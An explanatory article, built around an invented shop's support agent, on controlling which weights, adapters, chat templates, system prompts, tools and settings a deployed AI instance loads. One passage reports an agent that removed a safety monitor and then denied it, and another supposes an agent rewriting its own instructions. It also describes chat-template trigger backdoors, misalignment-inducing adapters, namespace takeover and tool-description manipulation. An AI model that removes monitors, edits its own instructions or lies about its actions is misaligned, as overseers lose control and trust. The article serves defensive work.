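# Controlling which weights, system prompts and tools a deployed AI instance loads

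## What a deployed AI instance loads, and why it matters

An AI instance is one running copy of an AI system, together with everything it has loaded. The largest part is usually the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. An instance also loads written instructions, descriptions of the software it can call, settings, documents and sometimes notes from earlier sessions. Ordinary program code connects these parts, and together they make up the instance's configuration. Changing any part can change what the instance does, and many are small text files that anyone with access can edit in a minute.

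In standard terms, a developer trains the model, an operator deploys it in a product, and a user uses that product. Controlling a configuration means deciding which of them may change which part, and then making sure the instance loads the parts they approved.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define an instance more narrowly in *IDs for AI Systems*. They tie it to one user and one context window (the text a model can take in at once), so each chat session is a separate instance. They did so because two sessions with the same system can behave differently, either because of what the user typed or because an attacker hijacked one of them. Under the wider definition, two instances can also behave differently because they loaded different files.

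### A customer-support agent

Fennel is an invented online shop for kitchen appliances. Its customer-support agent answers questions about orders and can issue refunds. The agent runs on a 70-billion-parameter open model, one whose weights anyone can download. Parameters are the numbers a model learns. Real models of this size are easy to find. For example, the Swiss Apertus family gained new 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions on 24 July 2026, according to Hack Apertus, a hackathon series that uses them. The size of a model's weights is roughly its parameter count times the bytes per parameter, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains. At two bytes per parameter, Fennel's weights take up about 140 GB. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* gives the same figure for a model from Meta.

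| Component | What Fennel's agent loads | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion parameters, about 140 GB | The model's developer |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Small files that come with the weights | The model's developer |
| Adapter | One file of extra weights for a polite support style | An outside contractor |
| System prompt | One page of instructions | Fennel's support team |
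| Sampling settings | A few numbers | Fennel's engineers |
| Tool definitions | `look_up_order`, `issue_refund`, `search_help_pages` | Fennel's engineers |
| Retrieval documents | The help pages that the third tool searches | Fennel's writers |
| Persistent memory | One file of notes on customers and open cases | The agent, as it works |
| Harness | The program that runs the whole thing | An open-source project |

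The last column matters as much as the others. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a design for running agents on personal devices, assumes that the suppliers of the model, the agent code and the connected applications do not trust one another. Fennel has no particular reason to trust all of these suppliers either.

### What each part does

The weights hold the model's general knowledge and tendencies. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the numbered pieces the model operates on, and a mismatched tokenizer would give the model the wrong numbers for the text. These files vary widely in size, though size is a poor guide to influence. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, swiss-ai's *Apertus-v1.1-4B*, a smaller relative of the 70-billion-parameter model, has two weight files of 4.98 GB and 2.67 GB, a tokenizer file of 17.1 MB, and a generation settings file of 111 bytes.

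A language model continues a sequence of tokens, and the chat template is the file that turns the system prompt, messages and tool definitions into that one sequence, with special markers for who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two chat models that were built from the same base model but expect different markers, and would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. The template can also contain its own instructions. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) inserted a directive into the template of a 7-billion-parameter model, which changed 77.5% of its outputs on 120 test tasks.

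Sampling settings control how the software picks each next token from the model's candidates. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely one, and higher temperatures give more varied text. For Apertus, swiss-ai's *Apertus 70B 2509* recommends a temperature of 0.8 and a "top_p" of 0.9, which limits the choice to the most likely candidates that together hold 90% of the probability. When Su and colleagues raised their test model's temperature, a single number in a settings file, from 0 to 0.7, a third of its outputs changed.

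An adapter is a small file of extra weights applied on top of the base model. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes how software can add, switch or delete adapters without changing the base model. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* describes one adapter that takes up about 6 MB, compared with about 700 MB for the full model.

Something that small can still do broad damage. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained an adapter for a 32-billion-parameter model on 6,000 pieces of code with security holes, then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. With the adapter loaded, 3.4% of the answers were coherent and misaligned, in ways that went well beyond programming. Training all the model's weights on the same data gave 0.3%, but full training isn't reliably safer, since it gave about 19%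 when the training data was bad medical advice. The adapter's rate is low, and answers to open-ended questions are a poor predictor of how a support agent would treat customers. But if Fennel's contractor used bad data, the trouble might not show up in anything like a support conversation, where Fennel would naturally look.

The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions. In Hugging Face's demonstration, one line asking for the style of a pirate makes the model answer a question about eating helicopters in pirate talk. Tool definitions list the actions the agent can take. Hugging Face's *Tool use* describes a tool as a function that the model can choose to call, and the model works from a description of the function, not its code. Retrieval documents are texts that the harness looks up and adds to the model's input. If Fennel's help pages contain last year's returns policy,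 customers will probably be given that policy.

Persistent memory, the set of notes an agent keeps between sessions, can hold much of what users would call the agent's character. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes an agent called Ada, which runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models with unmodified weights. Ada's values, manner and memories are text that its software inserts again in every session. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) goes further, treating an agent's identity, memory and own code as the lasting part and the model, harness and host machine as replaceable. However, *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) points out that a new model may use the same stored information differently. So if Fennel switches to a newer model and copies the memory file across, the agent may act differently on the same notes.

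The harness is the ordinary software that builds the prompts, runs the tools and keeps the memory. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same models inside several harnesses on 63 hard command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 57% of them in a harness called OpenHands and 30% in one called PI, but GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. One of the causes was that PI's command shell has no default time limit, and 34 runs across two benchmarks hung on a command that never returned.

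*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found smaller effects when it tested three models in three harness settings on AI research tasks. The best score out of three attempts moved by at most 0.035 for any model, and the ranking did not change. Average scores moved somewhat more. Taking the best of three attempts hides the runs that a harness spoils, so the scoring may partly explain the smaller effects. The average seems more relevant to an operator whose customers get one attempt each.

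### One line changed, same model name

Suppose Fennel's system prompt allows refunds of up to $50 without a colleague's approval, and somebody changes the limit to $500. The agent will now give $500 refunds on request, though its weights and model name are the same. Or suppose the description of `issue_refund` ends with an instruction to confirm the order first, and somebody cuts that sentence to save space. The refund software hasn't changed, but the agent is no longer told to do the check that led it to call `look_up_order` first.

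Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case of the first kind from April 2026. Anthropic had added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, to make the answers shorter. The line capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and most final answers at 100. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. After users complained, engineers removed prompt lines one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed that the line caused a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic removed the line four days after shipping it.

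In common tool-calling protocols, a model gets only a tool's name, description and input format. In a controlled experiment, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two tools with identical functions. They added a sentence to one tool's description calling it the most effective choice, one that "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 then called the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the unedited one in 10.5%. Even when the descriptions were identical, the tool listed first got most of the calls.

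The experiment measured a choice between duplicate tools, so the sevenfold difference wouldn't carry over to Fennel's three different ones. GPT-4.1 is also an old model now. The general point has held up better. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) gave agents the same operations through two interfaces, and the agents' behaviour still differed substantially.

### Hashes, signatures and pinning

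Fennel can easily detect changes like these by comparing the files' hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents, whether the file holds one word or 140 GB of weights, and any change to the file gives a different hash. Under SHA-256, a standard method, the hash of "hello" begins `2cf24dba` and the hash of "Hello" begins `185f8db3`, although the two words differ by a single bit.

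A manifest lists the components of a configuration with a hash for each. In a six-component example from Su and colleagues, somebody has tampered with the system prompt. The prompt's hash begins `f957c9` instead of `c23ca1`, while the other five hashes match, so the comparison shows which component changed. The check detects changes only to the components the manifest lists, which are called its coverage. The manifest in the experiments described above left out the chat template and the temperature, so the changes to both passed the check every time.

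A hash alone may not reveal tampering, because an intruder who can replace Fennel's system prompt might also be able to replace the manifest with one that contains the new prompt's hash. Digital signatures address this. The head of support signs the approved prompt with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key approved exactly this content. Without the private key, an intruder cannot produce a valid signature for a different prompt.

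An old prompt with a valid signature still passes, so Fennel also has to pin the version, which means tying a component to one exact version or hash so that its name cannot come to refer to something else. The Apertus repository mentioned earlier has had seven commits (recorded changes) under one name, the latest being `5e18f2c`. The security company Protect AI lists the edits to an open 70-billion-parameter Llama model after its first upload, including changes to the tokenizer settings, generation settings and chat template. To get the files that Fennel tested, its start-up script has to request their specific commit, because requesting a model by name alone loads whatever the newest commit contains.

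### Integrity and safety

All three techniques serve integrity, which means that a component is the approved one. Hashes can't show whether the approved component is safe. Su and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that identity evidence certifies that the deployed component is the one on record, not that it is safe or correct.

A deployed instance can fail a hash check without behaving any differently, or pass one and still perform worse. When Su and colleagues reworded a system prompt without altering its meaning, the hash changed but none of the model's decisions did. A mismatch is therefore only a reason to investigate. Anthropic had approved, tested and deliberately shipped its word limit, so every hash would have matched while the product got worse. The hashes would also have matched for a bug that Anthropic shipped in March 2026, which kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning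 from some sessions and made it forgetful. The faulty code had passed human and automated review.

I think integrity is worth the trouble because every safety test is a test of a particular configuration.

 If Fennel tests one prompt and runs another, its test results describe an agent that no customer ever meets.

### Where unapproved changes come from

An unapproved change can come from a mistake, an outside attacker, an insider or the AI system itself. For example, an engineer might upload last month's draft of the prompt by mistake, or a supplier might edit a file under an unpinned name, which Fennel then loads at its next restart. Hashes and pinning catch most mistakes like these.

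Signatures are useful against an outside attacker, who wants the change to go unnoticed and will alter the manifest as well if possible. The threat extends to public weights, which need no secrecy. Abdollahi and colleagues cite earlier research in which removing a single critical parameter wrecked the quality of a model's output.

Insiders are harder to defend against, because they have legitimate access and may hold the signing key. In 2025, xAI reported an unauthorised edit of this general sort to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. A disloyal key holder can produce a valid signature, so the defence has to be requiring more than one person to approve a change.

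The AI system itself belongs on the list because agents can write files. Fennel's agent updates its memory file by design. If the harness also gives it write access to the folder with the system prompt, the agent can rewrite its own instructions. It might do this in a clumsy attempt to finish a task, or because a customer's message tricked it. Components that learn while they run raise the same problem, but a person would not recognise their changes as file edits.

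### Hosted and self-hosted models

How much of this Fennel can check depends on who runs the model. Fennel's model is self-hosted, meaning Fennel runs it on machines it owns or rents. With a hosted model, Fennel would send its system prompt, tool definitions and messages to a developer's servers and get text back. The developer would keep the weights, tokenizer, chat template and serving software, so Fennel could not hash them. Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction between centralized deployment, where an organisation runs the system for its users, and decentralized deployment, where users run it themselves.

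A hosted service can also use models besides the one the customer asked for. In experiments by Li and colleagues, one configuration specified DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the provider's standard fallback, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, handled the image inputs on four tasks. The researchers noticed and reported this, but a shop using a hosted service might not notice.

How much the developer controls depends on the product. With Claude Code, Anthropic supplies the harness and system prompt along with the model, so its changes in spring 2026 reached users directly. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing their complaints from normal variation in feedback. The changes did not affect the company's API, through which operators connect their own software to the models. An operator with its own harness and prompt would have avoided the problems while using the same weights.

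An operator who self-hosts makes nearly all of these choices and has to check them too. The launch command in swiss-ai's *Apertus v1.5 8B* sets the maximum context length, turns on automatic tool use and selects the program that interprets the model's tool calls. The instructions also have the operator download a prebuilt software package containing a modified version of the serving program. The package's version label begins with the word "latest", which ordinarily points to the publisher's most recent upload, so copying the command as written does not fix which version of the software runs the model.

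## How an instance is assembled at start-up

When Fennel's engineers restart the support agent, they type a command that contains a model name, an adapter name and the path to a folder. Software then finds the files that each name refers to. A name can refer to different files from one restart to the next, like the "latest" label in the Apertus instructions, even if nobody at Fennel has edited anything.

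### From launch to the first answer

Suppose Fennel gets its model from Hugging Face and runs it with vLLM, an open-source program that loads a language model and answers requests for text. The agent then starts up in seven steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who supplies it | Can it change without notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Resolve the model name | An account name and a model name | One commit and its files | The model's developer, through Hugging Face | Yes, unless Fennel requests a specific commit |
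| 2. Load the weights | Weight files and a configuration file | 70 billion numbers in memory | The model's developer | Not if the commit is fixed |
| 3. Attach the adapter | A name and a file path | The same model with a polite style | The outside contractor | Yes, if somebody replaces the file |
| 4. Build the system prompt | The harness's standard text and Fennel's page | One block of instructions | The harness project and the support team | Yes, with any harness update |
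| 5. Request the tool list | The address of a tool server | Names, descriptions and input formats | Fennel's engineers | Yes, the server can send a new list |
| 6. Read project files and memory | The path to a folder | Settings and notes | Fennel's engineers and the agent itself | Yes, the notes change daily |
| 7. Apply the chat template | All the text so far and a customer's message | One sequence of tokens | The model's developer | Not if the commit is fixed |

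In the second step, according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the software reads the model's dimensions from the configuration file, builds an empty model of that shape, fills it with the stored parameters and spreads them over the available hardware. Hugging Face's library splits saved models larger than 50 GB, so Fennel's 140 GB would come as at least three files, plus an index of which file holds which parameters.

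The weight values in memory also depend on choices outside the weight files. The configuration file normally sets the number format, but the operator can override it at launch, so the same files can produce slightly different values. If the weights don't all fit in memory, the library can keep the rest in a folder on disk and read them back each time the model computes. A hash Fennel took at download wouldn't cover the copy in that folder.

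In the later steps, the harness sets how much authority each piece of text has. Abdollahi and colleagues say that labelling the model's input is a central responsibility of an agent. Trusted instructions go under the system label, and customers' requests, past messages and outside data go under the user label. Developers train models to give priority to text under the system label. So if Fennel's harness put the memory notes there, a note that began as a customer's remark would have the same authority as the refund policy.

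Operators can't always read every layer of the prompt. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's system prompt, for example, though customers can append their own instructions. Fennel's harness is open source, so its engineers can read all of it. Once the template has joined everything into one sequence, the model produces the first token of its answer to the customer asking about a late toaster.

### Names that can point to new content

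An operator requests a specific commit through the `revision` setting. Without it, the software downloads the latest version of the main branch, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*. The setting also accepts a branch or a tag, but a publisher can move either to new content, so only a commit hash pins the files. The software saves the files under a path that includes the full commit hash, so Fennel can find out afterwards which version it got, even if its script specified only a name.

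A name can also pass to a new owner. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anybody could register the name again and upload a different model at the old address. They found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry each offered customers several models whose original owners had left Hugging Face. For each platform, they registered an abandoned name and uploaded their own model. When they deployed the model, it gave them access to the environment it ran in.

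In the simplest case, the old model disappears first and its users notice an outage. But if the developer moved the model to a new account before deleting the old account, Hugging Face redirects requests and downloads keep working. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops, and the same line of code fetches the stranger's model without interruption. Google now scans daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment, which protects its customers but not companies that use their own download scripts.

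A pinned commit protects such a shop because a commit's id depends on its contents. Either the stranger's repository lacks that commit and the download fails, or it has the commit and Fennel gets the original files.

The name of a hosted model can also come to refer to a different version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) contrasts `gpt-4o`, which OpenAI can point at a newer model, with `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, which stays with one version. The weights, built-in prompts and safety filters behind the short name can all change while the operator's code stays the same. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that providers should let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and give assurances that they are doing so. The assurances matter because an operator using a dated name has to trust the provider, whereas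 Fennel can check a commit id for itself.

### Files and repositories that run code

Some file formats for storing weights can also run code when loaded. Pickle, a long-standing format in Python software, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and loading the file carries them out. Most of these instructions only put data in place, but some can import a function that exists on the machine and call it, so a malicious pickle file can run an attacker's commands on Fennel's server as it loads. Safetensors, a newer format, removes this danger by storing data in a fixed layout with no instructions to carry out. It doesn't stop anybody from swapping one set of weights for another, which takes a hash check or a signature to detect.

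Pickle remains common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. One reason, according to *PickleBall* (2025), is that publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file next to it. Hugging Face's library loads the safetensors file when both are present, so the pickle file is harmless unless other software loads it.

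Hugging Face uses a tool called PickleScan to check uploads for malicious pickle files. But *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) points out that PickleScan relies on lists of permitted and forbidden operations, and such lists are never complete. PickleScan also wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files when Qin and colleagues tested it. Their own scanner caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones, though on a test set they had put together themselves.

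Another defence is a restricted loader, which blocks any operation outside an approved list. *PickleBall* proposed a loader of this kind, which rejected 51 of 252 harmless models in the paper's evaluation. Fennel can avoid these trade-offs by loading only safetensors files, if its model comes in that format.

Some repositories also contain program code, because the standard library doesn't support their model's design. Hugging Face's library is meant to run this code only if the operator sets the option `trust_remote_code` to true. Hugging Face advises operators who do this to pin a commit as well, since the code may change after they have read it.

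Fennel leaves the option at false, but this didn't work in some versions of vLLM. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, versions from 0.10.1 onward could run a repository's code at start-up without checking the option, before the server had handled any request. Version 0.14.0 fixed this, but vLLM's programmers had written "true" directly into the code of two files, each for a particular model family. For those models, the operator's "false" had no effect until version 0.18.0. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), the public advisory on this last flaw, explains that it survived two earlier fixes because they covered other routes to the same result.

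In a milder case, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, announced in September 2026 that versions 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 of Hugging Face's Transformers library saved one kind of repository code to disk before asking for consent. The code still didn't run unless the operator agreed, but CERT/CC warned that a later load of a trusted model might pick up the saved file. Hugging Face replied that this couldn't happen with files from its site, because each saved file's path includes the commit hash of the repository it came from. The reply seems right, and it shows that naming files by hash can prevent mix-ups as well as detect them.

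### Chat templates that nobody reviews

The chat template comes in the same download and is also a program. Developers usually write templates in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, and the template runs again for every request. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to templates that can be hundreds of lines long. The added lines did nothing until a user's message contained a certain phrase, then put the researchers' instructions ahead of the operator's system prompt. Across eighteen models, average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase appeared, and the researchers measured no loss when it didn't.

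They also tested agents on simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work. With the phrase present, two models followed the planted instruction in 61% and 69% of cases. A third did so in 19%, mostly because it kept to the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning. Without the phrase, none of the three did so in more than 0.8% of cases, so Fennel's ordinary tests would almost certainly miss the problem. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same weakness and reports tests on six open and three closed models.

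Repackaged models carry the most risk. Developers tend to release full-size weights, which other people compress into GGUF files that contain both the weights and the template. Unlike a pickle file, a GGUF file can't call functions while it loads, but its template still runs later. When Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered GGUF models to Hugging Face, the site's scanners raised no warning, because they check for malware and unsafe code and a template is ordinary text. The researchers later removed the models and reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, another distributor. Neither had committed to a fix when the paper was published.

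An operator can compare its template with the one in the developer's original repository. Fogel and colleagues doubt that this would work at scale, because many organisations edit their templates for good reasons and each edit would trigger an alert. Their objection is fair for a site with about 180,000 GGUF repositories, but Fennel has only one template, which an engineer can read in an afternoon and then pin.

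### Adapters swapped on a running server

vLLM can attach an adapter at launch. As vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* explains, the server then lists the adapter as if it were another model, next to the base model, and each request names the one it wants. This leaves room for a quiet mistake. If a harness update put the base model's name back into the requests, the adapter would stay loaded but unused, and customers would get answers without the polite style.

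The operator can also allow the server to load adapters while it is running. A single request can then add an adapter, or replace an existing one with different weights under the same name, without interrupting the server. This is useful in some kinds of training, where an adapter changes continually. An optional plugin can download an adapter from Hugging Face the first time a request names it. Runtime loading is off by default, and vLLM warns against using it in production except in an "isolated, fully trusted environment". If Fennel did turn it on, a hash check at start-up would not detect any later swaps.

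An adapter whose hash matches the approved file could still be only partly in effect, because one launch option limits adapters to certain parts of the model.

### Settings files in a project folder

Many agents read settings from the folder they work in. A team can keep these settings with its code, so everyone who copies the project gets the same ones. But anyone who can change the project can also change how the agent behaves on a colleague's machine.

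Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, tested this in Claude Code for the security company Check Point and found three flaws. First, a project's settings file could list commands that ran automatically after the user answered one general question about trusting the folder, without the separate approval Claude Code normally asks for. Second, other settings could approve the project's own tool servers in advance, so their start-up commands ran before the user had answered that question. Third, a project could redirect Claude Code's traffic, including the user's API key (the password to a paid account), also before the user had answered. Anthropic fixed all three in 2025, taking 19 to 61 days for each.

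According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule in a shared project file that allows Claude Code to take an action without asking now takes effect only after the user trusts the folder, while a rule that forbids an action applies at once. A project file can no longer turn on the mode that skips permission prompts. The difference makes sense because a permission added by a stranger could be an attack, while an added prohibition is usually just a nuisance.

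### Which setting wins

The organisation, the project and the user may all set the same option. In October 2026 Anthropic's documentation gave this order for Claude Code, from the highest priority to the lowest:

1. Managed settings, which an organisation deploys to its staff
2. Settings that a user adds on the command line for one session
3. Local project settings, which belong to one user in one project
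4. Shared project settings, which a team keeps with its code
5. User settings, which apply to all of one user's projects

If a team's shared file selects Claude Sonnet 5, a developer who prefers Claude Opus 5.5 can select it in the local file, which changes only that developer's sessions. The organisation's managed settings take precedence over both files, but selecting a model there only sets a default that staff can change. To rule out other models, the organisation has to deploy a list of permitted ones.

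Some settings don't follow this order. Claude Code merges most lists, so if the team's file allows one command without asking and the user's file allows another, it runs both without asking. Environment variables, settings that a program reads from the system it runs in, have their own rules. `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` overrides the model setting in every file, but `ANTHROPIC_DEFAULT_MODEL` applies only if no file sets a model. For a few security options, a stricter value from a lower level overrides the organisation's.

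An organisation's managed settings can also conflict with each other, because it can deliver them through Anthropic's web console, through device-management software or in a file on each machine. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and, apart from a few options, ignores the rest. If a company limits its staff to two approved models with a file on each machine, and a colleague later uses the console to change something unrelated, the limit stops applying because the console ranks higher. No warning appears. The status screen names the skipped source, but someone has to check it. Administrators can now choose to merge the sources instead.

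The settings in effect can also change during a session. Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits immediately, and it checks the console for new settings every hour.

### The resolved configuration

Fennel's harness has simpler rules. The launch command overrides the project's settings file, which overrides the company's. Even so, no single file shows the resolved configuration, which is what the agent runs on once the software has looked up every name, settled every conflict and combined every layer. Here it is for one restart, with invented values and shortened hashes.

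| Component | In the source files | In the running instance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A name and the branch `main` | Commit `a91f3c0` |
| Number format | Not set | 16-bit, from the model's configuration file |
| Repository code | `trust_remote_code` is false | None loaded |
| Chat template | Not mentioned | Hash `77e0b2` |
| Adapter | `support-style` and a file path | Hash `c58d14`, applied to all supported parts |
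| Temperature | 0.3 in the company file, 0.7 in the project file | 0.7 |
| System prompt | The harness's text and Fennel's page | One text, hash `0be926` |
| Tools | The address of the tool server | Three definitions, hash `e4417a` |
| Memory | A file path | This morning's notes, hash `5d20f8` |

Fennel needs to check the right-hand column, because the middle column could stay the same between two restarts a week apart while the commit, the adapter and the tool definitions all changed. A manager who reviewed only the company file would approve a temperature of 0.3 for an agent that runs at 0.7. Anyone who reviewed the source files would also overlook the chat template, which doesn't appear in those files.

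The record also has to be based on what the software actually loaded. In the flawed versions of vLLM, a record copied from the operator's settings would have listed `trust_remote_code` as false while the repository's code was running. The harness would have to list the code modules in memory to catch that.

For the text components, Fennel could run a sample conversation through the chat template and hash the result, which would cover the system prompt, the tool definitions and their order. Fennel also has to hash the template file itself, because a template like the ones Fogel and colleagues altered produces normal output until a trigger phrase appears, so it would pass the first check.

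## Who may change the weights, prompts and settings

Different people can change different components of Fennel's resolved configuration. The people allowed to change a component are often not the same as the people able to change it. For example, Fennel may have a rule that only the support team edits the system prompt, while every engineer who can log in to the server is able to edit the file that contains it.

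| Who | What they can change | How the change reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The model developer's staff | Weights, tokenizer, chat template | A new commit, if Fennel chooses to load it |
| Outside suppliers | Adapter, harness | A new file or a software update |
| Fennel's support team | System prompt, help pages | An edit to a text file |
| Fennel's administrators | Anything on the server, including other people's access | A login with full rights |
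| Customers | Their own messages and, indirectly, the memory notes | A conversation |
| The release system | Every file it installs | An automatic run after each approval |

A release system is a program that takes approved files, runs tests on them and copies them to the servers. It needs write access to everything it installs, so anyone who edits its script or steals its password can replace the system prompt without access to the support team's folder. Customers have the least power, but the agent writes its memory notes from their conversations, so a customer can affect what the agent loads later.

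With a hosted model, the developer's staff could do all this and more without sending Fennel a single file.

### How OpenAI ranks instructions

Some developers publish a document called a model spec, which gives the full ranking they train their models to apply when instructions conflict. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish these documents with little independent guidance on how to write them.

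OpenAI published the latest edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. OpenAI calls customers who build on its models "developers", which includes operators like Fennel.

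OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the edition from a year earlier, defines the levels. They are applied here to Fennel's agent as if it ran on an OpenAI model.

| Level | Who supplies the instruction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Spec and its detailed policies | Don't help anybody make a bomb |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | Stricter rules for younger users |
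| Developer | Fennel | Refund up to $50 without approval |
| User | The customer | Refund my toaster |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a weak default | Avoid swearing |
| No authority | Tool results and quoted text | The wording of a help page |

A higher-level instruction overrides a conflicting lower-level one, and at the same level a later message overrides an earlier one. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. A customer can override a guideline without saying so, for example by asking for a realistic pirate voice, which implies some swearing. A help page that contains "refund this customer in full" has no authority unless the agent has a higher-level instruction to act on the page's contents.

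Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. The new edition leaves more to the model's judgment because, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models increasingly face situations their instructions don't address.

OpenAI moved one rule, the duty to control and communicate side effects, from root level, where no operator or user could override it, to user level, where either can explicitly waive it. The practical effect may be small, but an operator who had relied on the old rank would have needed to read OpenAI's change log to learn of the change.

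### Why a ranking doesn't control edits

The ranking depends on each message's label, or role, and under OpenAI's definitions the application sets that role. The model has no information about who typed the text. If an engineer at Fennel raises the refund limit from $50 to $500 without permission, the new limit has the same authority as the old one. No higher rule conflicts with it, so a model that followed the ranking perfectly would pay out the $500.

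Access control applies to the file instead. The server or code repository checks which account is making the edit and refuses it if that account lacks permission, whatever the text contains. Fennel still needs the ranking to handle a customer who types "ignore your refund limit", because customers are allowed to send messages.

A file permission also applies the same way every time, while a ranking is a tendency learned in training. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the week before the new edition came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. An agent whose account lacked permission to remove the monitor would have had to break through a technical barrier first.

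### Staff edits to Grok's system prompt

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. In February 2025, users discovered that its system prompt contained an instruction to disregard sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to The Verge's *Grok's white genocide fixation caused by 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), xAI blamed an unnamed employee who had come from OpenAI. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, said the employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

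Another edit to Grok's prompt went live at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. For hours afterwards, Grok raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including a video of a cat drinking water. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Somebody had circumvented xAI's review process for prompt changes.

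xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI gave no names and didn't explain how the edit got past review. In its replies, Grok attributed the edit to a "rogue employee", but those replies can't replace xAI's edit records as evidence. Futurism's *Grok AI Went Off the Rails After Someone Tampered With Its Code* (2025) noted that both edits touched on subjects that concerned Musk personally, though Babuschkin had denied that Musk was involved in the February one. It also noted that no regulation at the time required xAI to keep its promises.

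xAI kept the promise about publication only in part. In July 2025 Grok began posting antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed a prompt that described it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this text had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI was updating the public copies by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically as it went live.

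The arrangement worked as promised a few days later, when Willison could link to the exact edit in which xAI told Grok 4 that its answers "must stem from your independent analysis". However, in September 2026 xAI listed its collection of Grok prompts as last updated on 18 November 2025. It seems much more likely that the public copies were out of date than that the prompts for a heavily used chatbot hadn't changed for almost ten months. xAI did release the system prompt of its coding agent, Grok Build, with the rest of that program's code in July 2026.

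A prompt edit also may not fully explain a model's behavior. Willison quotes Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt edit could account for the July replies, since a similar edit wouldn't push other companies' models into racism. If that's right, xAI also had a problem in its model's weights or training, and guarding the prompt file perfectly wouldn't have fixed it.

### Approved changes that made Claude Code worse

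Nobody circumvented anything in the Claude Code failures of spring 2026. Anthropic approved all three of the changes that caused them.

| Change | Reason for it | Shipped | Undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Long waits made the program seem frozen | 4 March | 7 April |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions left idle for over an hour | Resuming a session would cost less | 26 March | 10 April (bug fixed) |
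| One line limiting the length of answers | The new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy | 16 April | 20 April |

Reasoning effort sets how long the model works on a problem before it answers. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and a notice in the product explained the change. Users could switch back to high, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff. Its tests had detected the drop in quality, but the company had misjudged how much users would mind.

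The bug that made the model forgetful was in the code that cleared old reasoning. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, so it rarely came up in testing. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's own servers made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

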